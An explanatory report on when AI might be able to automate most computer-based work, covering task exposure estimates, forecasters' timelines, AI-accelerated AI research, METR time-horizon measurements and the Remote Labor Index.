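# When AI could automate most computer-based work, and why the effect on jobs may come years later

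## What does it mean for AI to automate most computer-facing work?

Computer-facing work is work whose inputs and outputs all pass through a computer, so a person could in principle do it from anywhere with an internet connection. Examples include bookkeeping, programming, translation and answering customers by email. AI systems already do parts of this work, and some forecasters expect them to be capable of 90 percent or more of it by about 2028. Many of those forecasters, and most economists, expect employment to change later, perhaps well into the 2030s. Both expectations can be right, because AI can become able to do work before it changes who has a job. Some of the disagreement among forecasters arises only because they mean different things by "90 percent".

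### Tasks, jobs and occupations

A task is one recognisable piece of work, such as matching a bank statement against a company's ledger. A job is the set of tasks that one employee does, and statisticians group similar jobs into occupations. Most research on AI and employment starts from O\*NET, a US Department of Labor database that divides 1,016 occupations into 18,796 tasks (Hatgis-Kessell, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026, *Estimating Time Spent on Work Tasks*).

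Economists work with tasks because a new tool usually changes the cost or speed of particular activities and rarely replaces a whole job at once. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite a 2003 study in which the economist David Autor and co-authors found that American work had moved away from routine tasks between 1960 and 1998. Most of that shift happened within occupations, so counting only job titles would have missed it.

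Knowledge work is a wider term than computer-facing work because it covers any work that consists mainly of handling information and making judgements, and some of that work needs physical presence. Surgeons and schoolteachers, for example, are knowledge workers, but they can't do their jobs entirely on a computer.

### How large the computer-facing workforce is

US statistics have no category called knowledge work. The nearest is "management, professional, and related occupations", which is also the government's definition of the professional workforce, according to *The Professional and Technical Workforce* by the Department for Professional Employees, AFL-CIO. In October 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics put 44.9 percent of the country's 164.2 million employed people in this group and another 9.9 percent in office and administrative support. Together the two groups include about 90 million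 people, or 55 percent of employment. This count is generous because it includes nurses and surgeons.

The usual measure of computer-facing work dates from the pandemic. *How Many Jobs Can be Done at Home?* (Dingel and Neiman, 2020) estimated that people could do 37 percent of US jobs entirely from home, and that these jobs paid 46 percent of all wages. At present employment, that share is about 61 million jobs. Dingel and Neiman used O\*NET survey answers to rule out occupations whose workers, for instance, spend every day outdoors or hardly ever use email.

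Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, later had a language model label every O\*NET task as remote or not. It labeled 34 percent of tasks as remote, close to the older figure. But only 13 percent of occupations had all five of their most important tasks labeled remote, or 18 percent when counting only the top three. The gap probably comes partly from the standard for what counts as remote. In 2020 a doctor's video call was an acceptable consultation because the alternative was no consultation. The stricter count seems more useful for judging what software could take over, although it rests on a model's labels and a small manual check. A third or slightly more is a fair working figure for the computer-facing share of US work, but the share of occupations that are entirely computer-facing is much smaller.

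Telework figures are lower still. In 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, 22.4 percent of people at work teleworked for at least some of their hours and 10.5 percent for all of them. Telework is a poor measure of computer-facing work, because a clerk does the same tasks at home as in an office. But it suggests that the use of AI may also lag behind what the technology allows, since remote work has been possible for years and employers and workers still use it for far fewer jobs than they could.

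### AI agents and drop-in remote workers

A chatbot returns text that a worker then uses. An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, so it can run code, browse the web, operate a desktop, edit files and work through many steps towards a goal. *The Delegation Divide* (Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño, 2026) distinguishes the two by who owns the task. A worker using a chatbot still owns the task and does it faster, but can hand the task over to an agent.

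*The AI Labor Debate* (Tawil, 2026) discusses the "drop-in remote worker", an agent that a company could take on much as it takes on a remote employee, without redesigning its procedures. The company would give it a login, a manager and some instructions, and it would learn the rest of the job as a new hire does. Because redesigning procedures is slow, such an agent would reduce one large cause of delay.

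Companies that invested heavily in remote work during the pandemic have since adopted generative AI faster than similar firms, according to research by Gregor Schubert summarised in UCLA Anderson Review's *Your Remote Job May Help AI Replace You*. These companies had already moved their work into files, messages and shared systems, and had hired managers who could run work done that way.

### One clerk's job, from capability to employment

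Tawil divides the argument for large-scale job loss into three premises: AI becomes able to do most white-collar tasks, employers adopt it quickly, and new jobs don't make up for the ones lost. Headlines tend to merge these premises. The example of an accounts clerk at a wholesaler shows how one can hold without the others.

According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Bookkeeping, Accounting, and Auditing Clerks*, these clerks post transactions, assign costs and income to the right accounts, produce reports, check figures and reconcile differences between records. Almost all of these tasks are computer-facing. The United States had 1.53 million such jobs in 2025.

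**AI can do the work.** The capability date is the first date at which AI can do a stated share of the work to the standard expected of an employee. That date has passed for some of the clerk's tasks. Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño give bank reconciliation as a task that an agent with access to both systems completes from start to finish. Whether the date has passed for the whole job depends on the standard. They had two language models rate every O\*NET task against the publicly available agents of October 2026. By these ratings, agents could do substantial parts of every task of payroll clerks, a closely related occupation, but could finish only 16 percent of the work without a person doing an essential step or checking the result.

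Judgements differ on that last condition. Human raters scored 300 of the tasks and classed 50 as "fully delegable", but the models' consensus rated 42 of those 50 as only partly delegable. Both sets of ratings implied that an agent could do most of the work, but they differed on whether a person still had to check it. A forecaster who thinks the work still needs checking will name a later capability date than one who doesn't.

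**AI does the work.** Nothing changes at the wholesaler on the capability date. The firm still has to buy a system, connect it to the bank and the ledger, decide who approves payments, and probably run it beside the clerk for some months. Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño found that access was the most common barrier in office occupations, where 64 to 74 percent of the work, depending on the group, relies on systems, data or places that an agent would not normally reach. The deployment lag is the time between the capability date and the date when AI does a stated share of the work. Scott Alexander's version, the "diffusion gap" in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, runs from when AI could do 90 percent of knowledge-work jobs to when it does half of them.

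**Employment changes.** The employment effect is the change in jobs, hours or pay that results. Suppose the agent now handles most invoices. The wholesaler might dismiss the clerk, move them to disputed bills and late payers, or leave the post empty when they retire. The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects 85,600 fewer of these jobs by 2035, a fall of 6 percent, and expects the remaining clerks to take on a more analytical and advisory role. It also projects 144,100 openings a year, all to replace people who leave. The decline averages roughly 8,600 jobs a year, so employers could make the whole reduction without layoffs by not replacing some departing clerks.

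Employment can also fall before AI does any of the work. A firm that expects good software next year can stop filling vacancies this year.

### Exposure, and why whole jobs lag behind tasks

Much of the published research measures exposure, the share of a job's tasks that AI could do or speed up, whether or not anyone uses it for them. Exposure is closest to capability, but it doesn't directly measure any of these events. It doesn't show when AI will be deployed, and a highly exposed occupation can keep all its workers.

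*The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* gives the clearest picture of how exposure is spread. In it, Arnon, of the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, combined US employment figures with ratings that Eloundou and colleagues published in 2024. The ratings are of how much of each task AI could complete at high quality.

| Share of the job's work that AI could do | Share of US jobs |
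|---|---|
| None | 29% |
| Some, but less than half | 29% |
| Half or more | 42% |
| *of which* 90 to 99 percent | more than 25% |
| *of which* all of it | about 1% |

AI could do about 40 percent of the work in the economy, weighted by pay, but it could do every task in only 1 percent of jobs. The second figure is much lower because a job can't be fully automated if even one of its tasks needs a person.

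The row above it shows that more than a quarter of jobs are just short of complete exposure. An advance that covered the last few percent of the work in those jobs would raise the "all of it" figure from 1 percent to more than 25 percent, while a larger advance elsewhere might not change it at all. Progress measured in whole jobs could therefore look negligible for years and then come quickly.

Whether the effect on jobs would come quickly depends on the last few percent of tasks, those left to people. The Economic Innovation Group's *The Last Ten Per Cent* argues that these tasks may determine the quality of the service and can become more valuable as the rest get cheaper. Two occupations with the same average exposure to AI can also differ in how that exposure is distributed, with one having it concentrated in a few tasks and the other having a little in every task.

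The Penn Wharton figures are dated, because Eloundou and colleagues made their ratings with GPT-4 in mind, before agents could work for hours on their own. Newer ratings by Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño suggest that far more work can still be partly delegated to AI than fully delegated. In these ratings, 51.9 percent of US work is at least partly delegable to an agent, but only 3.7 percent of work across high-income countries is fully delegable. These estimates are also uncertain, since the partly delegable share worldwide was 35 percent with one of the two rating models and 51 percent with the other.

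Exposure also overstates how much work firms will find worth automating. Arnon assumes that they will eventually automate 23 percent of exposed tasks, which cuts the affected share of GDP from 40 percent to just under 10. That 23 percent comes from a 2024 study of computer vision by Svanberg and colleagues. Computer vision has different costs, so the figure is a rough guide at best.

### What "90 percent" can refer to

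Suppose the accounts clerk's job has ten tasks that fill a 40-hour week, and AI can do nine of them. Those nine take 28 hours. The tenth, settling disputed invoices with suppliers, takes the other 12.

A steadily improving AI system would reach 90 percent automation on three different dates, depending on whether we count tasks, working hours or jobs. AI can already do 90 percent of this clerk's tasks, but those tasks take up only 70 percent of the clerk's hours. To reach 90 percent of hours, it would also have to do two-thirds of the dispute work. The share of jobs is still zero for this clerk, because AI can't yet do the whole job. If one clerk in five handles no disputes, AI can do 20 percent of the jobs in the occupation. To reach 90 percent of jobs, it would have to settle disputes well enough to do the work of seven in eight of the remaining clerks.

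Counting occupations gives a fourth date. Each occupation then has equal weight, so bookkeeping, with 1.5 million clerks, counts the same as a trade with a few thousand members. The date also depends on when an occupation counts as automated. If AI must be able to handle every variant of the occupation, this date will probably be the last, but if handling a typical job is enough, it could come sooner than the date for jobs.

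Real occupations diverge about as much as the invented one. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues estimated how long workers spend on each O\*NET task and recalculated exposure by time:

- For massage therapists, 44 percent of tasks are exposed but only 16 percent of working time. The exposed tasks are things like keeping treatment records.
- For actuaries, 37 percent of tasks are exposed and 89 percent of working time, because analysis and calculation fill most of the day.
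- Bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks drop out of the 25 most exposed occupations altogether. Posting a transaction is quick, and the researchers find that judgement and dealing with people take up more of the time in clerical jobs like this one.

The direction of the corrections is more certain than exact figures like 89 percent, because O\*NET records how often workers do a task but not how long it takes. The researchers had a language model rank tasks by length, then fitted the durations to a seven-hour working day. The model's rankings agreed moderately well with those of workers in five occupations.

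Software alone could reach a target of automating 90 percent of computer-facing work, but not 90 percent of all US jobs, as long as 29 percent of those jobs include no tasks it can do.

Even one person's tasks can be automated years before their job is. In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), a staff researcher picked three pieces of their own work and estimated when AI would do each well enough to use. The researcher gave AI even odds of being able to rebuild an interactive economic model by late 2027, publish an article on two websites by mid-2028, and write the article by late 2028 or early 2029. The researcher expected the job to last "a handful more years" after that, shifting towards whatever AI still did badly, such as asking good follow-up questions in a live interview.

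## When do forecasters expect AI to be able to do most of this work?

The main forecasts of when AI will be able to do most computer-based work range from 2027 to about 2050. The earliest forecasts shifted to sooner dates during 2026, mostly because of evidence that AI is speeding up AI research. Forecasters who expect later dates doubt that faster research will soon give AI the abilities that ordinary jobs need. Growth in the computing power available for training new models may also slow from about 2030.

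### The main forecasts

Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, predicted one of the earliest dates. In February 2026, he expected AI to do most computer tasks within 12 to 18 months, or between February and August 2027. Scott Alexander was much less certain. In Astral Codex Ten in June 2026, he gave AI a 25 percent chance of being able to do 90 percent of knowledge-work jobs by 2027, a 50 percent chance by 2034 and a 75 percent chance by 2045.

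The AI Futures Project is a small forecasting group that wrote *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI takes over its own development during 2027. Its latest forecast, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 2026), gives a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. The group forecasts what would happen if nobody deliberately slowed development.

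Ege Erdil argued for much later dates in a 2025 essay for Epoch AI. Erdil's median estimate was that remote work would be fully automated in about 20 years, with a 30 percent chance of this happening within ten. Erdil noted that most people would find even that timeline aggressive, although many in the AI field expect a much shorter one.

In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts and superforecasters (people with an unusually good record in forecasting tournaments) when AI would beat 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming that this happens before 2100, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster said 2047, according to *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026).

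| Forecaster | Made in | What AI must be able to do | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suleyman | February 2026 | Most computer tasks | February to August 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | All white-collar work | 35 to 65% chance before 2028 |
| Alexander | June 2026 | 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 25% by 2027, 50% by 2034, 75% by 2045 |
| Erdil | 2025 | All remote work | 30% within ten years, median about 2045 |
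| Superforecasters | April and May 2026 | Beat 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median 2047, if this century |
| AI experts | April and May 2026 | The same | Median 2050, if this century |

### How much of the spread comes from definitions

Forecasters estimating when AI can do most tasks will name an earlier date than those estimating when it can do whole jobs, as in the example of the accounts clerk's week. Alexander's other estimates roughly indicate how many years a stricter definition can add. Alexander's median estimate is that AI will take another four years after reaching the 90 percent threshold to clearly outdo the greatest geniuses in nine fields out of ten. The institute's panel was asked about AI well below genius level, but its milestone covers every occupation. If that stricter milestone also adds about four years, the difference in definitions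 explains roughly a quarter to a third of the 13 to 16 years between Alexander's median and the panel's.

Different definitions probably don't explain why the AI Futures Project's forecast is earlier than the panel's. The project's milestone requires AI to be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks, which is harder than Alexander's milestone and probably at least as hard as the panel's. Yet Lifland and colleagues think it could well arrive some twenty years before the panel's dates. Some of this gap may exist because the panel answered half a year earlier, but most of it looks like real disagreement about the pace of progress.

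Erdil's date of 2045 is late partly because it includes some of the deployment lag. Erdil counts remote work as automated when AI revenue matches what the world pays people to do it, and AI companies could earn that much only if customers were already using AI for the work. Erdil's reasoning therefore implies that AI would be able to do the work before 2045.

The forecast date also depends on the choice of statistic. Alexander's median is 2034, but the single scenario Alexander considers most likely has this level of AI in 2031.

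Even people who share a definition and a model can disagree widely. In August 2026, Eli Lifland, Daniel Kokotajlo and Brendan Halstead each forecast when an "Automated Coder" would arrive, meaning AI so good that the leading AI company would sooner dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*). Kokotajlo's median was November 2027, Halstead's January 2029 and Lifland's January 2030. Kokotajlo and Lifland differed much more on the date by which they were 90 percent confident it would arrive, which was April 2030 for Kokotajlo and October 2070 for Lifland.

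### Extrapolating from trends

Alexander argues for early dates. He thinks AI is already clever enough for most knowledge work, since it can answer questions in quantum physics, but is held back because it gets confused, makes things up and is poor at acting on its own over long stretches. The length of task that AI can complete, called its time horizon, has been growing exponentially, and Alexander expects that trend to reach human-level performance near the early end of the forecast.

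The difficulty is in knowing which time horizon would be enough. The AI Futures Project used time horizons to date the Automated Coder until its authors decided that nobody could say what length of task corresponds to it, or whether any finite length does. In August they added a method based on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so they extrapolate the uplift minus 1 and assume that it doubles at regular intervals:

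months to go = doubling time × log₂[(uplift needed − 1) ÷ (uplift today − 1)]

Kokotajlo's median inputs were an uplift of 2 today, an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder, and a doubling time of five months. The doubling time applies to the uplift minus 1, which has to grow from 1 to 19. That takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the Automated Coder would arrive in May 2028.

However, nobody knows today's uplift well. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measured a speed-up of only 1.04 to 1.2 times, but thought this too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part in the study. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, privately estimated 1.7 for all AI research labour, of which coding is the part that AI helps most. Anthropic employees' estimates averaged 4 in an April survey. With the other inputs unchanged, raising the uplift from 1.2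 to 4 moves the forecast for the Automated Coder from May 2029 to September 2027.

Forecasters can also extrapolate revenue, which has the advantage that customers rarely pay large sums for something useless. According to *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (Todd, 2026), the revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annualised rate of 8-fold in early 2026.

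Erdil also used revenue, but to argue for later dates. Wages make up about 60 percent of US output, and Dingel and Neiman estimate that jobs people can do from home account for 46 percent of wages. Those jobs pay $7.4 trillion a year in the United States and perhaps $20 trillion worldwide, allowing for poorer countries having fewer of them. Erdil calculated that the revenue of Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, would reach $20 trillion in seven or eight years if it kept growing at the same rate.

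Erdil expected AI's revenue growth to slow. Internet companies' revenue doubled every year on average in the 1990s, but its growth slowed tenfold after the dotcom boom. Erdil thought AI's growth rate would most plausibly fall by about 30 percent with each doubling of revenue, which would extend the timeline from eight years to decades.

Growth at the AI companies has since sped up. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, a July 2026 review for the 80,000 Hours podcast, Wiblin judged that OpenAI and Anthropic were on track for combined annualised revenue of more than $200 billion by the end of the year. Growing a hundredfold from there, to $20 trillion, would take until the end of 2029 at the 2025 growth rate, or until the mid to late 2030s with Erdil's 30 percent slowdown. Even Erdil's reasoning therefore now implies an earlier date than Erdil gave in 2025.

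Both calculations probably overstate the revenue needed. Wiblin cites a Redwood Research analysis that found AI completes the tasks in METR's time-horizon tests for about 3 percent of what a person would cost. If AI companies charge far less than human wages, AI could do most remote work while those companies earn much less than $20 trillion.

### AI that speeds up AI research

If AI makes AI research faster, all these extrapolations give dates that are too late. In what forecasters call recursive self-improvement, AI does part of the research behind the next model, and that model then does a larger part of the research behind the one after it. Alexander describes the strength of this effect as one of the biggest unknowns in the forecast, because nobody has seen what happens when research talent is far more plentiful than computing power.

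The best evidence so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), a small team spent 11 weeks on the assessment, studying internal data on models, computing power and staff, and interviewing about 15 employees. The team found that Anthropic's models had been improving about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the twelve months before. It was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain this, and tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI.

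The measured acceleration varied widely, from 1.1-fold to 2.9-fold, depending on how the team analysed the benchmarks, and it fell to 1.4-fold when the team included models from other companies. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including the reasons for crediting AI with the acceleration, so outsiders can't check the 80 percent figure.

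Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* why, if the doubling is real, the researchers themselves must be working much more than twice as fast. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

1. Models improve through more training compute and through better algorithms. Suppose that each used to contribute half of the progress. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, overall progress doubles only when algorithms improve three times as fast. Cotra estimates 2.5 to 3 times, and works with 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the size and cause of the acceleration.
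2. Better algorithms take both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. In a simple economic model that gives the two equal weight, progress grows with the square root of labour. Doubling the rate of discovery therefore takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times.
3. Faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so labour has to keep growing just to hold the new pace. Cotra's final guess is that AI now speeds up Anthropic's researchers about tenfold, with a wide margin either way.

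Anthropic's staff informally report a twelvefold speed-up, which is consistent with this result, but people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. The result is also very sensitive to its starting point. If overall progress is only 1.4 times as fast, the first two steps give about a threefold speed-up.

An earlier estimate, by Kwa (2026), was based on Anthropic's report that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did between 2021 and 2024. Assuming each line was as good and as concise as before, Kwa inferred that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's modelling.

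Lifland and colleagues used METR's result to forecast a "Superhuman AI Researcher", roughly the point at which an AI company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Extrapolating the recent pace of progress gives a date between July and the end of 2027, depending on the method. Extrapolating the speed-up reported by staff gives mid-2028. Their full model gives February 2027 when they keep only the simulated futures that match METR's estimate. All of them now think the milestone will probably come in 2027.

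Most of these methods rely on data or staff reports from one company, Anthropic, so their agreement is weaker support than it seems. If Anthropic's recent pace turns out to be a temporary jump, several of the forecasts will be wrong for the same reason.

A Superhuman AI Researcher also wouldn't necessarily be able to do an accountant's job. The forecast for all white-collar work assumes that automated researchers would quickly build AI that is good at everything else. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, expects them to do so. Erdil doubts that AI research will be automated so far ahead of other remote work.

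### Reasons to expect a later date

Erdil argues that a researcher's job is as full of messy detail as other jobs, so AI shouldn't master it much sooner. Research also needs experiments and real-world data, which would limit progress even with an almost unlimited supply of researchers. Erdil gave only a 10 percent chance that, within a decade, algorithmic progress would speed up tenfold for at least a few months without a large increase in computing power.

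METR's findings don't refute that estimate, since a doubling is far less than a tenfold increase. But they count against another of Erdil's expectations, that progress wouldn't accelerate substantially until AI had automated much of the economy.

Some historical evidence suggests that research gets harder as researchers get better tools. An AI researcher told Wiblin that some work that took a year during a doctorate a decade ago would now take an afternoon, partly because of shared code. Yet AI progress stayed roughly constant over that decade, and Anthropic's research staff grew from tens to thousands without a radical speed-up. Wiblin concludes that if a company replaced all its researchers with AI, its rate of progress could merely double, or it could rise 10-fold or 20-fold.

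Another doubt is whether current training methods will teach AI to do work that a program can't easily check. Companies now improve their models largely through reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, in which a model attempts a problem many times and a program rewards the attempts that succeed. This works well for code, because a computer can run it and check whether it passes the tests. A program can't check a negotiation with a supplier in the same way, and the results of a business strategy may take months to appear.

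If skills learned on checkable tasks carry over well to other work, more of the same training might be enough to automate most office work. Otherwise, AI could become a superhuman programmer while remaining mediocre at running a small business. Wiblin found no good public evidence on how much carries over, and no measurement of whether AI is improving faster at clean tasks or at messy ones. This seems the most important gap in the case for 2027 or 2028, because METR's evidence comes largely from checkable tasks. Impressive results in mathematics don't fill the gap, because proofs are also checkable and Wiblin already assumes that AI will become superhuman at them.

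AI may also lack some ability that current methods can't easily supply. Wiblin suggests original insight and people's ability to learn something unfamiliar from a few examples. Alexander adds lasting memory, since today's models rely on notes to themselves instead. These proposals deserve some caution because a similar one failed recently. In autumn 2025, many people in the industry thought AI agents would stay unreliable until someone found a way for them to keep learning on the job. Useful agents arrived within about two months, though as far as Wiblin could tell, nobody had solved that problem. Companies had trained larger models for longer. Dwarkesh Patel, whose podcast interviews did much to spread the sceptical view, now expects superintelligence by 2030, according to Mowshowitz.

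The last reason is the supply of chips for training. AI companies have increased their training compute quickly, partly by buying chips and memory that would otherwise have gone into phones, games consoles and ordinary computers. By 2030 they will be taking a huge share of world production, so this source of growth will run out. Alexander expects supply to become tight around 2028.

If AI doesn't reach the threshold in the next few years, before a compute squeeze, the remaining progress would be slower. Alexander's probabilities fit this pattern. They rise more slowly over time, from 25 percent by 2027 to 50 percent by 2034 and 75 percent by 2045.

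### How forecasts moved during 2026

The year began with forecasters pushing their dates back. Wiblin had spent the winter preparing a video on why experts' timelines were getting longer, and published it just as opinion reversed. By July, Wiblin counted five developments that pointed to an earlier date:

- Useful agents arrived about a year earlier than expected.
- AI companies' revenue grew faster than almost anyone had predicted.
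- Anthropic reported that AI was speeding up its own work.
- One of its models, Mythos, achieved six months of progress in three.
- Long chains of reasoning turned out to cost less than Wiblin had feared.

Wiblin weighed these against AI's continued poor performance at messy, real-world work, such as managing a shop. The growth of time horizons did not change Wiblin's forecast, because it was as fast as Wiblin had predicted. On balance, Wiblin's expected date moved about one year earlier, which seemed typical of people who follow the field. Wiblin had found full automation of AI research in 2028 barely imaginable but came to see it as plausible, though there was still a real chance, in Wiblin's view, that it would take until the mid-2030s.

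Wiblin was unsure in July whether progress had accelerated. The jump with Mythos might have come from the model's unusual size, and Anthropic's next model had improved only at the old rate. METR's assessment in November changed minds on this question.

Kokotajlo's forecasts show the shift most clearly. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and by August it was November 2027. That month, Kokotajlo also gave a 50 percent chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029. Three months later, even the group's more cautious members thought one was likely in 2027.

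The group's record is a reason to take its forecasts seriously, but also to treat them with caution. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65 percent of the pace in their scenario, a figure they later raised to 75 percent. They now interpret METR's assessment to mean that AI is speeding up progress 1.7-fold, five months earlier than in the scenario. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive, had put the chance of such a speed-up by November below 4 percent. They were too optimistic about 2025 and too conservative about 2026, so their November dates could easily be too early or too late.

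Mowshowitz agrees with the direction of the change but thinks some forecasters have gone too far. He puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent, and would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He thinks much of the new evidence only confirmed what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying for months about their own progress.

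People at AI companies expect AI to improve much faster than the public does. In August 2026 surveys that Anthropic published in October as *The AI expectations gap*, 91 percent of responding staff expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39 percent of US adults. The two groups largely agreed on what AI could already do, so they differed mainly over how fast it would improve. Staff may be better judges because they can see unreleased models and internal results. But people who expect rapid progress are more likely to take a job at an AI company. Making a Nobel-level discovery is also different from doing ordinary office work.

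## How much real computer work can AI complete today?

AI agents can now complete many well-specified programming tasks that would take a skilled person a full working day. They are much worse at producing finished work that a client or manager would accept. In October 2026, the best models met about two-thirds of the requirements that one research group sets for its own employees' work, and none met the full standard. The forecasts of 2027 and 2028 rely mainly on evidence from programming and AI research, but employers need finished work of every kind.

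### METR's time horizons

The best-known measurement is METR's time horizon. It is the length of task that an AI agent should complete at a stated success rate, usually 50 percent, where length means the time a human expert needs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method:

1. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do each task as quickly as they can. They have about five years' experience on average. The geometric mean of the successful attempts becomes the length of the task. Where METR has no reliable times, it mostly uses an expert's estimate.
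2. The AI agent attempts each task six times. A program scores the attempts, and reviewers check suspicious ones for cheating.
3. METR fits a curve that shows how the agent's success rate falls as tasks get longer.
4. The length at which the curve crosses 50 percent is the agent's 50 percent time horizon. The same curve gives an 80 percent horizon, which is shorter.

A two-hour horizon therefore describes how hard a task the agent can manage. The agent usually works several times faster than a person. Its chance of success also varies among two-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each one. GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

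Horizons doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 through 2025, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). In January 2026, the longest measured horizon was about five hours, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. That month, Cotra predicted that the record would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after Opus 4.5, had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, and by March Cotra considered the forecast much too conservative.

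An agent with an eight-hour horizon still can't replace an employee for a day. METR's tasks include all the background needed to do them, so the people it times are like new hires or outside contractors. Someone who already knows the project would often finish sooner, so eight hours on METR's scale may equal much less than eight hours of an experienced employee's work.

The tasks also come from a few technical fields, and METR expects horizons to differ enormously across all paid work. For example, much office work consists of operating a computer by looking at the screen, and in February 2026 Epoch AI noted that horizons for this kind of visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than METR's headline figures. At that ratio, a five-hour horizon in programming corresponds to three to eight minutes of clicking through menus and forms.

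Newer models are better at using computers. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6 percent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, up from 65.7 percent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra also needed about 40 minutes per task in simulations, down from 75. These scores don't translate into time horizons, so we can't tell from them how much of the gap with programming has closed.

### Why time horizons are getting harder to measure

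METR's original tasks have become too easy for the best models. Most took people eight hours or less, according to a February progress report by METR (2026). When an agent succeeds at almost all of them, METR has few failures from which to estimate the task length at which it would succeed half the time. For Opus 4.6, METR estimated 12 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

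Longer tasks would help, but they are expensive to make because someone has to spend days on each one to establish how long it takes. METR often has to guess instead. Horizons at high success rates are also hard to measure. METR doesn't publish a 99 percent horizon because doing so would require many more tasks, all of them very short, and a few broken ones could distort the result.

METR's update of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds tasks that take people far longer than those in the original suite, along with more open-ended ones. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review report, describes continued exponential growth in some abilities but weaker results on tasks that need judgement.

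Two of the new tasks show the weakness. In one, METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, which is part of its staff's job, and the staff considered none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more creative tests and wasn't surprised by the results, but thought a fuller understanding would need much more work. Two tasks are too few to show how fast judgement is improving, but they do show that an agent can be excellent at programming and still be unable to do another important part of a researcher's job.

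*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026), an outside statistical reanalysis of 26 AI systems' results on 228 tasks, dropped METR's assumption that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. It found that a 30-minute task was hardly more difficult for AI than a two-minute one, though the assumption held fairly well outside that range. An agent therefore needs to improve much less to raise its time horizon from three minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Progress through that range looks more impressive than it was, so it is a poor guide to how fast horizons will grow from here.

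METR treats its figure for the time people need for each task as exact, even when it rests on a few attempts or on a guess. In a second reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for this uncertainty and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. But counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons themselves by 28 to 47 percent, and a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short.

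Even an error of a factor of 2.3 would move a forecast date by only five to seven months, since it equals about 1.2 doublings and each doubling takes four to six months. The trend itself could be biased if METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest professionals, because those tasks would then look shorter than they are. ErnestScribbler couldn't test for this without more data from METR.

### Complete freelance projects

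The Remote Labor Index tests whether AI can complete an entire paid project. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, built it with Scale AI, a company that supplies data for training and testing AI. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes 240 projects, most of them bought from freelancers on Upwork who had already done the work for a client. Each project includes the client's brief, the files needed for the job and the professional's finished work.

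The projects cover 23 categories, including game development, architecture, product design, video production and data analysis. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. The averages are much higher, at 28.9 hours and $633, because a few projects took more than 100 hours.

An agent receives the brief and the files and produces its own version. Trained evaluators compare it with the professional's work and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's version as the commissioned job. The automation rate is the share of projects for which the agent's version is at least as acceptable as the professional's. The researchers first tried detailed checklists but abandoned them because a design could satisfy every item and still look unprofessional. Evaluators agreed with each other more than 94 percent of the time.

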